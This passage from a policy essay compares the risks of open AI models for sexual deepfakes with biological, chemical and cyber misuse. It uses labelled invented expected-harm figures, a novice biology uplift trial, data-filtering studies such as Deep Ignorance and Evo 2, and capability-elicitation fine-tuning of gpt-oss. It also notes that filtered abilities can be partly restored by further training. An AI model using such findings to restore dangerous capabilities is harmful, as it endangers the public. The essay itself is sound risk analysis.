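| Victims per success | 1 | 5,000,000 |
| Average victims a year | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Average if the response spares half of them | 25,000 | 25,000 |
| Victims in a year with at least one success, if the response spares half | about 25,000 | at least 2,500,000 |

The averages are the same, but halving the consequences is tolerable only in the deepfake case. About 25,000 women would still suffer, which is a serious failure. But police, platforms and support services could help them, learn from what went wrong and do better the following year. The yearly total would vary little by chance, so researchers could also tell whether a new measure worked.

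In the epidemic case, no attack succeeds in about 99 years out of 100. When one does, 2.5 million people die even if the response saves half of the victims. The response might save fewer, because hospitals would run out of beds and staff.

A government also could not easily tell whether its precautions were working. At these odds, there is an 82 per cent chance that 20 years will pass without a successful attack. If a new policy halved each group's chance of success, that figure would rise only to 90 per cent, so nobody could tell from 20 years without a successful attack whether the policy had helped.

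Mitigation is still worthwhile against an epidemic, because expected deaths are the number of attempted attacks multiplied by the chance that each succeeds and the deaths per successful attack. If governments halved all three, they would cut expected deaths by seven-eighths. Having a vaccine programme would not justify neglecting the measures that reduce attempts and their chance of success.

These numbers are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones. Narayanan and Kapoor object to basing AI policy on such probabilities because there is no useful record of similar events to calculate them from. But the contrast between the two cases doesn't depend on the exact values. It holds whenever a single success would do more damage than a society can absorb.

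### How the kinds of misuse differ

The entries in this table are rough judgements, and individual attacks could differ widely.

| | Sexual deepfakes | Biological | Chemical | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely attackers | Very many, often ordinary people | Very few | Few | Many, including criminals and governments |
| Materials and practical skill | A photograph | Specialised materials, equipment and laboratory skill | Restricted chemicals, equipment and safe handling | A computer and expertise, some of which AI can supply |
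| Control points after a model is open | Model hosts, app stores, payment firms, platforms | Suppliers of DNA and equipment | Chemical suppliers, customs | Software makers, network operators |
| Whether the harm is reversible | Partly: pictures can come down, but copies survive | No, and a disease may spread | No, but poisoning does not spread like an infection | Often partly, from backups |
| Time to respond | Hours before many people see it | Days or weeks before doctors recognise it | Minutes or hours | Minutes to months |
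| Computing the user needs | A home computer | Little, for advice | Little, for advice | Little for advice, more for large automated attacks |

Ruth's former colleague needs only a photograph, a computer and software to make a deepfake. Someone who wants a biological weapon can get advice from software, but still has to obtain materials and do delicate work by hand. A supplier can refuse the order even if the buyer has the model on a laptop, so prevention is still possible after a developer publishes the weights. Supplier checks, like payment controls against voice fraud, work however good the AI is. But if only some suppliers check their customers, a buyer can go to the others, just as legal action against deepfake sites may send people to other sites.

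Far fewer people want to cause mass deaths than want a nude picture of someone they know, so the police have fewer suspects to watch. But the threat of prison, which may deter a man with a job and a reputation, is much less useful against someone willing to die.

Cyber misuse is closer to the deepfake case, because the attacker needs no laboratory. The main difference is that defenders can repair the target. A software company that finds a flaw first can remove it for everyone who installs the update, while Ruth cannot alter her staff photograph to stop a generator from using it. Kapoor and Narayanan add that defenders have better access to their own systems and have long used automated tools to test them. They still expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at real risk, because many are poorly defended.

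Computing costs are a weak barrier to anyone who only wants advice from a model. Seger and colleagues estimated in 2023 that training the largest version of Llama 2, Meta's open language model, cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million, but running it cost about $4 an hour in processor time. An attacker who ran hundreds of automated hacking programs at once would need far more computing power, and the company renting out the processors might notice.

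### A laboratory trial

An image generator produces the harmful picture itself, but a chatbot can only advise someone working in a laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how much that advice helps beginners. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the leading chatbots as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

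For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without instruction on five tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus. The study used a virus not known to cause disease. The chatbots ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from.

Four people with chatbots (5.2 per cent) completed the three main tasks, compared with five (6.6 per cent) of those without. The chatbots seemed to help with parts of the work. In the chatbot group, 68.8 per cent succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The chatbot group also did better at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single chatbot, perhaps because a video can show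 people what to do with their hands.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a substantial effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without chatbots and 40.4 per cent with them. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, they estimated that chatbots made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

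In the invented epidemic case, multiplying each group's chance of success by 1.4 would raise the expected deaths from 50,000 to 70,000 a year. A multiplier of 2.62 would raise them to 131,000, and one of 0.74 would lower them to 37,000. This is only an illustration, because completing a laboratory task falls far short of carrying out an attack. But it shows that help that looks modest in a trial can matter a great deal when one success would be catastrophic.

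Unlike the trial's participants, real attackers would have to obtain a laboratory and materials and combine the tasks into one project. But they could also work in teams, take longer than eight weeks and use newer models. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. Nobody seems to have published a comparable trial with models from 2026. The study is good evidence that the chatbots of mid-2025 did not make beginners competent virologists, but weak evidence about what current ones could do.

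### How much time restrictions buy

Restrictions on the best language models seem to delay comparable open models by about as long as OpenAI's restrictions on DALL-E 2 did in 2022. Stable Diffusion followed DALL-E 2 by 4.3 months. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that open models caught up with the best closed ones after about three months on average. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, put the gap at four to eight months in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that December. Both estimates are now about a year old and describe general ability, so the gap could be longer or shorter for a specialised skill such as virology.

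Even a few months' delay can be valuable if defenders can use the time. In April 2026, Anthropic kept its Claude Mythos Preview model from the general public and gave it to selected organisations under Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had a similar tool. Kapoor and Narayanan call such efforts important but insufficient, and want the same help for organisations outside the technology industry. The artists and researchers to whom OpenAI gave early access to DALL-E 2 in 2022 could report problems with the model, but they could not make potential victims like Ruth any safer from later models.

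In biology, preparation takes longer. Even the first covid-19 vaccines, which scientists developed unusually quickly, took most of a year to reach the public. A lead of three to eight months might be enough to improve the screening of orders, but probably not to develop and distribute a new vaccine. Governments would have to start preparing before any model had the dangerous ability. Restrictions also give governments time only if companies maintain them, which xAI did not do with Grok.

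### Whether open models can be better protected than in 2022

Users could cheaply undo the filtering of Stable Diffusion 2.0's training data, but filtering may work better on specialist knowledge.

Stephen Casper, who co-wrote the 2022 essay on DALL-E 2, later helped to test this. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed documents related to biological threats from the training data, then trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. A simple word filter flagged suspicious documents, and a classifier examined some of them more closely. The filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computation used in training. The filtered models performed much worse than unfiltered ones on the removed subjects and about as well on others. The protection also withstood further training on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text about the removed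 subjects, far more than earlier methods could.

The difference is probably how much a filtered model still has to learn. An image generator has little left to learn, whereas specialist knowledge of biology consists of many separate facts that a model can't easily work out from the rest of its training.

However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. They were also small by current standards. The researchers tested them with written questions, and Hong and colleagues' trial suggests that such questions are a poor guide to laboratory work.

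Other tests have had mixed results. Before OpenAI released its open gpt-oss models in August 2025, Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI trained the larger one to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. It still did worse than OpenAI's closed o3 model, and at most slightly better in biology than existing open models. Seger and colleagues had recommended this kind of test, which examines what other people could turn a model into. But OpenAI was testing its own product, and the standard of being only slightly better than existing open models gets weaker with each release.

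James Black and colleagues (2025) reported a less encouraging result for Evo 2, an open model trained on genomes. Its developers had excluded from the training data the genomes of viruses that infect humans and other animals, but additional training restored some of the missing ability.

Filtering is also less promising against hacking. A model can write excellent code without training on virology, but finding flaws in software requires much of the same knowledge as writing it. Even in biology, one developer's filter does not limit what another developer's model can do.

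### Which predictions carry over

The case predicts that weapons-related capabilities will spread as image generation did, and that nobody will be able to recall an open model. The best counterargument is that spread depends on a few decisions. Seger and colleagues put the computing cost of training a leading model at $10 million to $100 million in 2023, so a small number of companies and governments could agree not to publish one. Such an agreement could work for a while, but as the cost of reaching the same ability fell, it would have to include more developers every year, and one refusal would break it.

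In the deepfake case, little prevention remained after the weights were public. For biological and chemical weapons, that conclusion reverses because suppliers can still refuse orders. This could change if machines and commercial laboratories take over more of the practical work, because attackers would then need less skill. Like suppliers, those laboratories would have to check their customers.

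Partial mitigation is also easier to live with for deepfakes than for a pandemic. Society copes, badly, with the sexual deepfakes that platforms fail to remove, but it could not cope in the same way with a pandemic that was only partly contained. Critics of restrictions can fairly answer that caution also leads to deaths if scientists without access to a capable model take longer to find a treatment. This is a strong argument for giving vetted researchers access, but a weaker one for giving it to everyone at once.

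Nobody has yet determined whether open language models have made a biological attack more likely. Sceptics can point out that nobody is known to have carried out a mass-casualty attack with their help, but the invented epidemic case shows that a period without attacks proves little. People who favour restrictions have only a small trial, which used old models and had an uncertain result. Both sides would learn more from repeating it with current models, more participants and people who have some training than from further written tests.

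It is also unclear whether AI will help cyber attackers or defenders more. Earlier automated tools came to be used mainly for defense, which is the best argument for making the new ones widely available. That pattern may not hold if models find flaws faster than hospitals and small agencies can patch them.

The deepfake case gives reason, though not conclusive reason, to doubt that governments will use the extra time that restrictions give them. In 2022, few officials were responsible for sexual deepfakes, and many did not regard them as urgent. By contrast, most rich countries already have agencies and budgets for epidemics and cyber defence.
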